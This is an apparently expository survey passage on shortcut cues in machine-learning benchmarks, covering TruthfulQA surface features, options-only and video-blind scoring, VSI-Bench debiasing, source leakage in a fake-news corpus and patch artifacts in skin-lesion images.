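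After filtering with AFLite, WinoGrande had 12,282 items. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set, compared with 94.0% for people. When RoBERTa saw only the words near the gap, it scored 50.0%, which is chance. Chizhov and colleagues found a similar result with a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, which scored 49.8% without the question text. They attribute this result to WinoGrande's one-word options, which leave little room for differences in style, so AFLite may not be the only reason for the chance-level scores.

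The filtering also deleted only one twin from many pairs, which left the other without the protection that twins give. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining items have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. A later system reached 91.2%, but according to the 2022 paper this is not evidence of much progress in common sense.

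*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises another concern, that a filtered test may not treat all models equally. Choosing items that are hard for one model could put that model at a disadvantage. On HellaSwag, BERT still scored highest even though it was used to filter the items.

### Six surface features in TruthfulQA

The classifier that scored 83% on the revised TruthfulQA did not reveal which cues it used. An audit from September 2026 looked for cues that people can interpret. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured six features of each answer:

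- the number of negations
- whether it begins with a negation
- the proportion of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of words

They trained a simple linear classifier on these features, using the 1,580 answers from the 790 two-option items. They kept both answers to a question together when splitting the data, so the classifier was never tested on one answer after training on the other. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It judged each answer separately, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 83% for choosing between options.

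Negation mattered most. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. But the negation comes partly from the benchmark's subject matter. Its questions are about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often that something does not happen.

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same features to 13 other benchmarks and compared the benchmarks by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. TruthfulQA scored 0.715. HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, scored 0.973, mainly because its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored only 0.509. But when Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on PIQA without the questions, it scored 77.1%, where chance is 50%. A low score on the six features therefore doesn't rule out other clues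 in the options.

To clean TruthfulQA, the researchers gave each pair of answers a score for how strongly it reinforced the cues:

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|, counting only features whose difference points the usual way

Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference in feature f between the correct and incorrect answers in pair i, measured in standard deviations. The weight β_f is how much the classifier relies on that feature. For example, if correct answers usually contain more negations, this feature raises a pair's score only if that pair's correct answer also contains more negations than its incorrect one. The method, Audit-Prune, removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUC above 0.53.

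Audit-Prune left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. AFLite, cut to the same number of pairs, left an AUC of 0.603, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune because it was designed to lower AUC. The ranking of 14 language models on the cleaned set had a correlation of 0.915 with their ranking on the full set, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

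Better evidence comes from 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features of a true one. The researchers trained classifiers on nine language models' representations of TruthfulQA answers. For five of the nine models, training on the cleaned set instead of the full one clearly raised accuracy on the new pairs. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. On another 131 pairs with natural wording, accuracy did not clearly change for any of the models. Cleaning therefore reduced the classifiers' reliance on these features but did not always remove it.

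### When a model works out the missing question

A model may also get a high options-only score by inferring the question from the options. Given "evaporation", "condensation", "precipitation" and "photosynthesis", a person might guess that the question is which one is not part of the water cycle. Choosing "photosynthesis" then takes some knowledge of science.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger had LLaMA-2 guess the question from ARC's options and then answer its own guess. They examined 43 cases in which it chose the correct option and had written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

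*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the options-only test on 12 newer models. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting models reason before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the question. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model chose the correct option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one.

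These results show that an options-only score can reflect inference about the missing question as well as bad cues. They don't show how much of the score comes from inference, because a model that guesses the right question will naturally answer correctly more often. The models' written reasoning passed several consistency checks, but it may still misdescribe how they reached their answers. Even skilled inference is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can answer the question it was given.

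Reading a model's reasoning can still help designers repair an item. In one item, the task was to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, so the shortcut no longer worked.

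### Grading free answers instead

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In their method, answer matching, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model only has to compare the two answers, not solve the problem.

They tested the method on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with this program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

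π = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| True or false for each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against a reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer on its own. Judging options separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% compared with 52%), but the two methods often differed on which items were correct. Similar average scores can therefore hide many errors that cancel out.

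For questions answered in ordinary language, the researchers compared the methods with human graders on parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Models also ranked differently depending on the method. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20% without the options. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, since options also let a model check its work or rule out answers it can identify as false.

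In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with the extra grading step. Models wrote longer responses when given options, because they often solved the problem first and then went through each option.

The larger drawback of answer matching is that it doesn't work for many multiple-choice questions, either because they make sense only with their options, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", or because they have several correct answers. Removing both kinds cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or programming, where good answers can differ widely. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well,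 so that a model that does well only under answer matching will arouse suspicion.

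## Answering questions about a video without seeing it

A video benchmark should be almost impossible to answer without the video, but models often do well with only the question and its answer options. Their score in this setting is called the blind score. It resembles a hypothesis-only baseline, except that researchers usually get it by prompting an existing model instead of training one on the items with the video removed. As in the options-only tests, prompting can miss patterns that a model trained on those items would find, so a benchmark with a low blind score can still contain a serious shortcut.

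### VSI-Bench and its regular answers

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench to test how well models understand the layout of indoor spaces. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Its eight tasks include counting objects, estimating sizes and distances, working out directions and planning routes.

The videos came from collections that already included 3D measurements, so a program could write the questions for seven of the eight tasks by filling in templates. For counting, the template was "How many {category}(s) are in this room?", and the program looked up the answer in the measurements.

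Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a number. For numbers, VSI-Bench gives partial credit through a measure called mean relative accuracy:

MRA = (1/10) · Σ_θ 1(|ŷ − y|/y < 1 − θ), for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y is the correct number. The formula compares the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, and gives a tenth of a point for each limit the error is below. If the correct count is 3, the answer "2" has an error of 33% and scores 0.4. If the correct count is 4, "2" has an error of exactly 50% and scores 0.

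Yang and colleagues left objects that appear only once in a room out of the counting questions. Most rooms contain only a few objects of any one kind, so "2" became the answer to 53% of these questions. According to *ReVSI* (2026), a later rebuild of the benchmark, a program that always answers "2" scores 62% on the counting questions. The extra nine points come from partial credit, which implies that "3" is the answer to about 23% of the questions.

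Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found other regularities. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so the word "dishwasher" nearly determines the answer to a size question. CV-Bench, a template-based benchmark of still images, has questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42.

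Yang and colleagues tested models without the video before releasing VSI-Bench. GPT-4o's score fell from 34.0% to 14.5%, and six strong models generally did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer for each task. They concluded that the video was essential. But one model, LongVILA-8B, scored 47.5% on the counting questions without the video because it often answered "2". Even with the video, GPT-4o scored no higher than the program that always gives the most common answer.

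### Prior knowledge and learnable patterns

Brown and colleagues distinguish between knowledge a model brings to the test and patterns it can learn from the test's questions and answers. A model may have learned the usual height of a refrigerator in its earlier training, but it can learn that "2" is the answer to most counting questions only from examples in VSI-Bench or similar data. An ordinary blind test mainly measures prior knowledge.

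Shortcuts that rely on factual knowledge and shortcuts that rely on patterns in a benchmark's questions behave differently as models grow. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, on VSI-Bench and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, scores without the video stayed flat as the model grew, and the gains came from the video. A larger model knows more facts, but that knowledge doesn't include how a particular program chose a benchmark's questions.

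### The Test-set Stress-Test

To measure the patterns that a model could learn, Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on the test itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Split the test questions at random into five groups, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds, without any images or video.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold, which it has not trained on.
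4. Repeat with a freshly trained model for each fold, until every question has a score.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got on each question before any fine-tuning.

For a multiple-choice question x, the score s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a number, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. The last step gives

Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

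where s₀(x) is the untrained score. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 both before and after fine-tuning, Δs(x) is zero, and the question was probably answerable from prior knowledge. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the other questions contained a pattern that gives the answer away.

The table shows the average scores. MMStar is a comparison benchmark whose designers excluded questions that language models could answer without the image.

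| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding the scores.)

The largest gains were on the two template-based benchmarks. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. GPT-4o's success there must come mostly from prior knowledge, so removing regular patterns from MMMU would do little to lower blind scores.

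Comparing MMStar with VSI-Bench shows why the extra training is useful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so an ordinary blind test would make the two look equally sound. Fine-tuning added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Qwen2-7B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and current models are far stronger. But the test measures how well a benchmark's text predicts its answers, not how well a particular model understands video. A stronger text-only model might find more patterns, so the gains in the table are lower limits on what a model could learn from the text.

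The exact figures also depend on choices in the method. On MMMU, averaging probabilities gives a change of −0.7 points, while counting correct answers gives +5.4, about the same as the gain on MMStar. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points. Random folds can put questions about the same room in both the training and test data, but keeping each room's questions together lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

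### Fine-tuning gains that need no video

A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test answers, because developers can run the same templates on other rooms and train it on the results. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions this way and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7.

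The advantage from watching the video grew by only 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4, so the scores with the video aren't enough to conclude that the model became much better at understanding space. The model may have learned more about space than the 1.6 points suggest, since it could have used the video for some questions that it could also answer from the text. The benchmark can't show whether it answered those questions from the video or the text.

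### Removing half of the questions

Brown and colleagues then removed the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%) and released the remaining 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| Fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Gap |
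|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After removing 54% with the filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| After removing 54% at random | – | – | 12.4 |

The comparison with random removal shows that the gap widened because of which questions the filters removed, not because the test was smaller. The gap also widened for Cambrian-S, a video model trained for spatial reasoning. It rose from 19.2 to 26.0 with the filters, compared with 19.4 after random removal. The gap barely changed for several models with low blind scores, which had presumably learned fewer of the patterns.

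The repair also removed useful questions. Based on calculations from the table, the fine-tuned model scored about 64% on the removed questions with the video and 56% without it, so watching the video still added almost nine points.

The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the smaller set as a separate test, not a replacement. They did not repeat the stress test on it, and the blind score of 32.0 suggests that some cues remain.

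Automatic removal worked less well. Iterative Bias Pruning removes questions in rounds, as AFLite does, and rescores the remaining questions after each round because deletions can create new cues. Pruning within each question type deleted 54% of the questions and widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. Ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions in two large groups removed 19.5% of the questions and left the gap unchanged.

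Which questions are deleted also depends heavily on the model that scores them. Brown and colleagues compared their language model with a random forest, a simpler classifier that used features such as the average size of each kind of object. Each model selected 200 questions to delete, and only about 19 were the same, though part of the difference may come from how each model's scores were calculated. On MMMU, deleting 100 selected questions had no more effect than deleting 100 at random, as expected for a benchmark with few learnable patterns.

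Other researchers have since used the smaller set to check for shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models each dropped by only 6.3 points on it, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0, and takes this as evidence of robust spatial understanding. This is weak evidence, because the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video lost only 8.4 points when tested with the video, even though it had learned to answer many of the questions without it. Scores without the video on both versions would be more informative.

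### Counting objects that are not there

*ReVSI* instead rebuilt the questions from new measurements. It corrected wrong counts and sizes, brought back questions about single objects, and added questions about the combined count of two kinds of object. These changes reversed the rankings of many models on the counting questions.

| Counting score | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 62.1 | 52.2 |
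| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 |
| VST-7B, fine-tuned on spatial data | 72.0 | 35.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the model behind VST-7B scored about 37 on both VSI-Bench and ReVSI. Fine-tuning added 35 points on VSI-Bench and slightly lowered the score on ReVSI. Not all of this difference comes from shortcuts, because ReVSI also corrects errors in VSI-Bench's answers, and a model trained on data with similar errors may have learned to repeat them.

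A second experiment shows more clearly whether models use the video. The researchers cut every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct answer was always zero. People answered all of these questions correctly. GPT-5.2 got 74.0% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 62.3%, but none of the six fine-tuned models got more than 8.1%. InternVL3.5-38B got 9.1%, and it usually still answered "2" when the whole video was black.

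These failures show that the models did not respond properly when the object was missing, but they don't prove that the models ignore the video when the object is present. The correct count in VSI-Bench is never zero, and most of the specialised models trained on data made the same way, so they may have learned never to answer "0".

### The dispute over VSI-Super

*Cambrian-S* (2025), by some of the researchers behind VSI-Bench, introduced a harder benchmark, VSI-Super, along with a model named Cambrian-S. The benchmark's two tests use much longer videos. In the recall test, an unusual object, such as a teddy bear, appears in four places during a video of up to four hours, and the model must list the places in the right order. In the counting test, the video joins clips of many rooms, and the model must count the distinct objects of one kind.

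*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple program could nearly solve the recall test. This baseline, NoSense, uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. NoSense examines one frame per second and keeps the four that best match "teddy bear". It then compares these frames with the places named in the options, such as a bed or a sink, and picks the option whose order fits best.

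NoSense scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos, compared with 45.0% for Cambrian-S, and about 95% on four-hour videos. The Test-set Stress-Test could not have detected this shortcut because NoSense uses the video.

Udandarao and colleagues examined how Cambrian-S counts objects in the counting test. The model starts a new segment whenever the picture changes unexpectedly, counts the objects in each segment, and adds up the counts. This works only if the video never returns to a room, which was true of every video in the test. The researchers repeated each ten-minute video, which leaves the number of distinct objects unchanged. The model's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% after two repeats and to 0% after five.

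The scoring rule makes the fall in scores look sudden. An answer twice the correct count has a relative error of 100% and scores zero, so a model that counts every room again will score close to zero after one repeat. The predicted counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats, which supports the critics' explanation.

The Cambrian-S researchers called the experiments sound but disagreed about what the recall result means. In a reply printed with Udandarao and colleagues' paper, they compared the test to hiding a phrase in a long document to see whether a language model can find it. A search function would find the phrase immediately, but the exercise can still measure how well the language model handles long texts. They had also assumed that the model would not be given the question while it processed the video, though they admitted that their paper had not made this clear.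 NoSense would not work under that condition, because it needs to be given the object to look for as the frames arrive.

Udandarao and colleagues answer that Cambrian-S also uses the question to retrieve frames, so NoSense follows the same rules. Withholding the question until the end might not block the shortcut either. A program could store SigLIP's descriptions of a four-hour video, one for each of its 14,400 seconds, and search them afterwards. To require the kind of memory the designers intended, the rules would probably also have to limit how much a program can store.

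The counting test caused less disagreement. The Cambrian-S researchers said they knew about the weakness, had left out repeated rooms to keep the first version manageable, and would probably need to add them to the next one.

### Blind scores of newer models

Current models can answer more questions without the video because they know more and reason better. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the questions and options from three video benchmarks.

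| Accuracy without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

They conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions, but this range includes lucky guesses. With the correction used for the hypothesis-only baselines, Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer about 44% of VideoMME's questions without guessing, and GPT-5 about 31%.

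VideoMME's designers tried to filter out questions that the leading model of the time could answer without the video, but, as with HellaSwag, the filter did not work for newer models. The small gain on VideoMME in the Test-set Stress-Test suggests that newer models succeed there mainly through knowledge and reasoning. In a training-set example from Zhang and colleagues, the question is where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are a sink, the floor, a counter and a wok. A model can choose the wok without seeing the video.

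The wording of the prompt also affects blind scores. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and from two medical benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored higher when they didn't mention that the image was missing than when they told the model it was missing and instructed it to guess. Models that weren't told often described an image that did not exist. A blind test that asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text, although the reason for the difference in scores is unclear.

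Across six benchmarks, including VideoMME, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores without the images. The ratio of the two scores is misleading because a model can earn part of its score without the images just by guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore subtracts the chance score from both scores before dividing, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did in their test without nouns. This correction can change how benchmarks compare. For one small model, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse have similar raw ratios (0.83 and 0.85), but their corrected ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, Asadi and colleagues' figures give a raw ratio of 0.63 and a corrected ratio of 0.45.

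### Filtering out what models answer blind

Designers often respond by deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the images. This also removes sound questions that the model guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues deleted a question if any of three models got it right, which removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. With four options per question, three models guessing independently would remove 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions.

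The same procedure can push scores below chance. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering. The questions have up to five options, so random guessing would give at least 20%. The filter had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image, so whenever the model gave the same answer with the image, that answer was wrong. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

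*Kairos* (2026), a video benchmark, used five models to check 25,707 draft questions with four options each, and removed 19,430 of them (75.6%). If a single correct answer was enough to remove a question, five models guessing independently at random would have removed about 76%. Real models don't guess independently, but the number of removed questions is still a poor measure of how many contained cues to the answer.

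In some benchmarks, the video adds almost nothing to models' accuracy. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) has 2,023 questions about videos of dementia care. The four models that scored highest without the video got between 82.3% and 84.8%, and adding frames changed their accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. One of them answered every question about clinical safety correctly from the text alone, probably because general medical knowledge was enough.

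*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit so far, covering 115 video benchmarks. It took up to 300 questions from each and compared models that couldn't see the video with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which saw 32 frames per video. A benchmark counted as broken if a model or program without the video came within five points of Gemini's score. The answer options alone were enough to break 17 benchmarks, and adding the question broke another 13. Five more broke when models or programs could also learn from other questions in the same benchmark, an attack based on Brown and colleagues' method.

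On some of those 35 failed benchmarks, particularly those that failed when the model saw only the answer options, Gemini scored close to chance even with the video, so a blind model could match it without the text giving the answers away. Song and colleagues report that newer benchmarks fail more often, 34% of those from 2025 and 2026 compared with 19% of earlier ones. They suggest this is because language models now write many of the questions and leave cues in them. But the earlier group has only 26 benchmarks, five of which failed, so the difference could be due to chance.

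Even the strongest models can still score low on a benchmark when they can't see the images or video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 visual tasks that models answer in their own words. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without. In three blind attempts at each task, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Many of the passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a seated musician could reach the director.

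## Labels given away by the source of the data

The place where data were collected can reveal the label. Suppose researchers train a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays of patients with pneumonia from one hospital and X-rays of healthy people from another. The hospitals use different machines and settings, so the network can label every image correctly, including any the researchers hold back for testing, just by recognising the hospital.

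Networks can recognise where data came from. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), a paper on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, cites earlier studies in which networks could distinguish X-rays from different hospitals.

The source of the data can help a model predict the label even when sources and classes match only partly. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 60% of the images from one come from patients with the disease, compared with 40% from the other. A network that recognises only the hospital can then score 60%, where guessing scores 50%.

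Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, explains why training can't correct the problem when sources and classes match completely. Each news article has content that bears on its truth and a style that comes from its publisher. If all the true articles come from one set of publishers and all the false ones from another, a rule based on truth and a rule based on style give the same answer for every article, and training favours whichever rule is easier to learn. Correcting this would require data that includes true and false articles from the same publisher, and a larger model would not remove that need.

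### A fake-news corpus with one genuine source

Verma audited ISOT, a widely used collection of English news articles also known as the Kaggle "Fake and Real News" dataset. Published models often score above 99% on it. It has 21,417 genuine articles and 23,481 fake ones, mostly about US politics in 2016 and 2017. The genuine articles all come from the news agency Reuters. The fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, so a true article from one of these outlets would presumably count as fake.

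Each article has a subject field. Genuine articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six others, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it labelled every test article correctly.

Removing the subject field is not enough, because the text also names the source. "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that only searched for this word would therefore label about 99.6% of the corpus correctly.

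The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake articles. When Verma split the data at random without removing the duplicates, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. A model could recall the labels of these articles instead of working them out.

Verma measured the effect of each flaw by training the same simple classifier, a logistic regression that uses words and two-word phrases, on four versions of the titles and texts. The scores are F1 for the fake class, and a perfect score is 1.

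| Version of the corpus | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original titles and texts | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| "Reuters" and opening place names removed | 0.9886 |
| Both corrections | 0.9814 |

Removing the duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, so the classifier could evidently label most articles correctly without having seen them before. Verma's conclusion that about a fifth of the original test score came from memorised articles therefore overstates the effect.

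Together, the two corrections lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The best of four simple classifiers still had an accuracy of 99.1% on the corrected corpus, with 68 errors in 7,766 test articles.

Most of the remaining cues are house style. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news-agency reports. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from picture credits and embedded clips on websites. Verma deleted the 1,000 most indicative words, and F1 was still 0.926. As with the annotation artifacts in natural language inference, many weak cues add up, so deleting the obvious ones has little effect.

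Results from small training samples support this explanation. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.870 after training on 271 articles and 0.933 after training on 543, which is 2% of the training set. Its only information about the world came from those articles, and 543 articles can't contain the facts needed to check thousands of others, so it must have relied mainly on style or topic.

### What happens when the topic or source changes

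Verma then trained models mainly on US political news and tested them on articles with other subject labels, including all the genuine world news. The best simple classifier still found 95.0% of the fake articles, down from 98.8% on the random split. But the share of genuine articles it labelled fake rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%.

DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT, did better than the simple classifiers on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993. After training on political news, it labelled about 77% of the genuine test articles as fake. Its F1 on validation articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so developers who chose a model by its validation score would have had no warning of this failure. The same pattern appeared in all five training runs.

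These results show that the models relied partly on topic. They don't show how a model would do without the source cue, because the genuine articles in this test still come from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets. Verma's split by date, which barely affected the scores, has the same limitation. Even the 95% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether an article is true.

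To test models outside these publishers, Verma used LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Three models trained on the news corpus had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none beat the majority baseline of 56.4% accuracy. Verma acknowledges that part of the drop in performance may come from the difference in length, since the statements average 18 words and the articles 415.

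### Coloured patches beside benign skin lesions

A cue can also appear in only part of one class. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches lie beside the lesion in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

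A patch therefore always indicates a benign lesion in these data, but about 81% of the images without patches are benign too. A program that used only the patch would do best to answer "benign" every time, which would score 89.5%, the majority baseline. The patch is useful mainly to a network that also examines the lesion, because it identifies half of the benign images.

Friedrich and colleagues took the explanation penalties and counterexamples that had restored accuracy on planted squares and tried them on ISIC19, a version of these data. They used VGG16, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. None of the methods raised its accuracy on their main test set, from which they had removed all images with patches. Their second test set has the same malignant images, but every benign image in it has a patch.

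| Training | Benign images without patches | Benign images with patches |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 88.1% | 94.2% |
| Penalty using Grad-CAM | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Penalty using contextual decomposition | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| Reward for highlighting the lesion | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 92.6% |

(Each figure is the accuracy on the whole test set, including the malignant images.)

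The choice of test images helps explain why the corrections had so little effect. In Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a network scores better by ignoring the square, because the square in a test image is usually misleading. No image in the main ISIC19 test set has a patch, so a corrected network has no misleading patch to ignore.

In the Decoy Fashion-MNIST training data, the square alone always identifies the class, but thousands of benign skin images have no patch, so a network has to distinguish them from the malignant ones in some other way. A network trained on the skin images may therefore have learned more about lesions than one trained on Decoy Fashion-MNIST learned about clothes.

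The most dangerous error would be for a model to call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it. Researchers can't measure how often this happens with either test set, because no malignant image has a patch. They would need new photographs of cancers with patches beside them, or would have to add patches to existing images.

### Whether the network used the patches

Friedrich and colleagues take the higher accuracy on patched images as evidence that the networks still used the patches to some extent. The malignant images are the same in both test sets, so the 4.6-point difference for the uncorrected network must come from the benign ones. If benign images make up 81% of each set, the network's accuracy was about 5.7 points higher on benign images with patches than on those without.

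But images with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons. Rieger and colleagues trained one network without any patched images, so it could not have learned that a patch means "benign". Its AUC was 0.88 on test images without patches and 0.93 on the full test set. An ordinary network had nearly the same scores, 0.87 and 0.93. Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because the patched images are consistently at a smaller scale, which may help even a network that ignores the patch. The difference in scale also suggests that the patched images came from a separate source, with its own cues.

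The ISIC19 results fit this explanation. If the patch caused the difference between the two test sets, the gradient penalty should have narrowed it, but the difference grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points.

Rieger and colleagues' own method, the penalty based on contextual decomposition, did raise AUC on patch-free images from 0.87 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. The gain may have little to do with the patches, since the same method improved results on Decoy Fashion-MNIST even when the masks marked irrelevant pixels. The gradient penalty lowered AUC to 0.75 in their experiment, but memory limits kept them from trying many settings for it.

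### Why the measure matters too

Heo and colleagues used a smaller network and reported accuracy separately for three groups of images. The last column of the table is the average of the accuracies for the two groups without patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
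| Penalty using contextual decomposition | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Gradient penalty and training on harmful changes | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The uncorrected network mislabelled 44% of the benign lesions without patches, probably in part because it had learned to associate a missing patch with cancer. The gradient penalty reduced this to 33%, but the share of cancers that the network missed rose from 20% to 37%.

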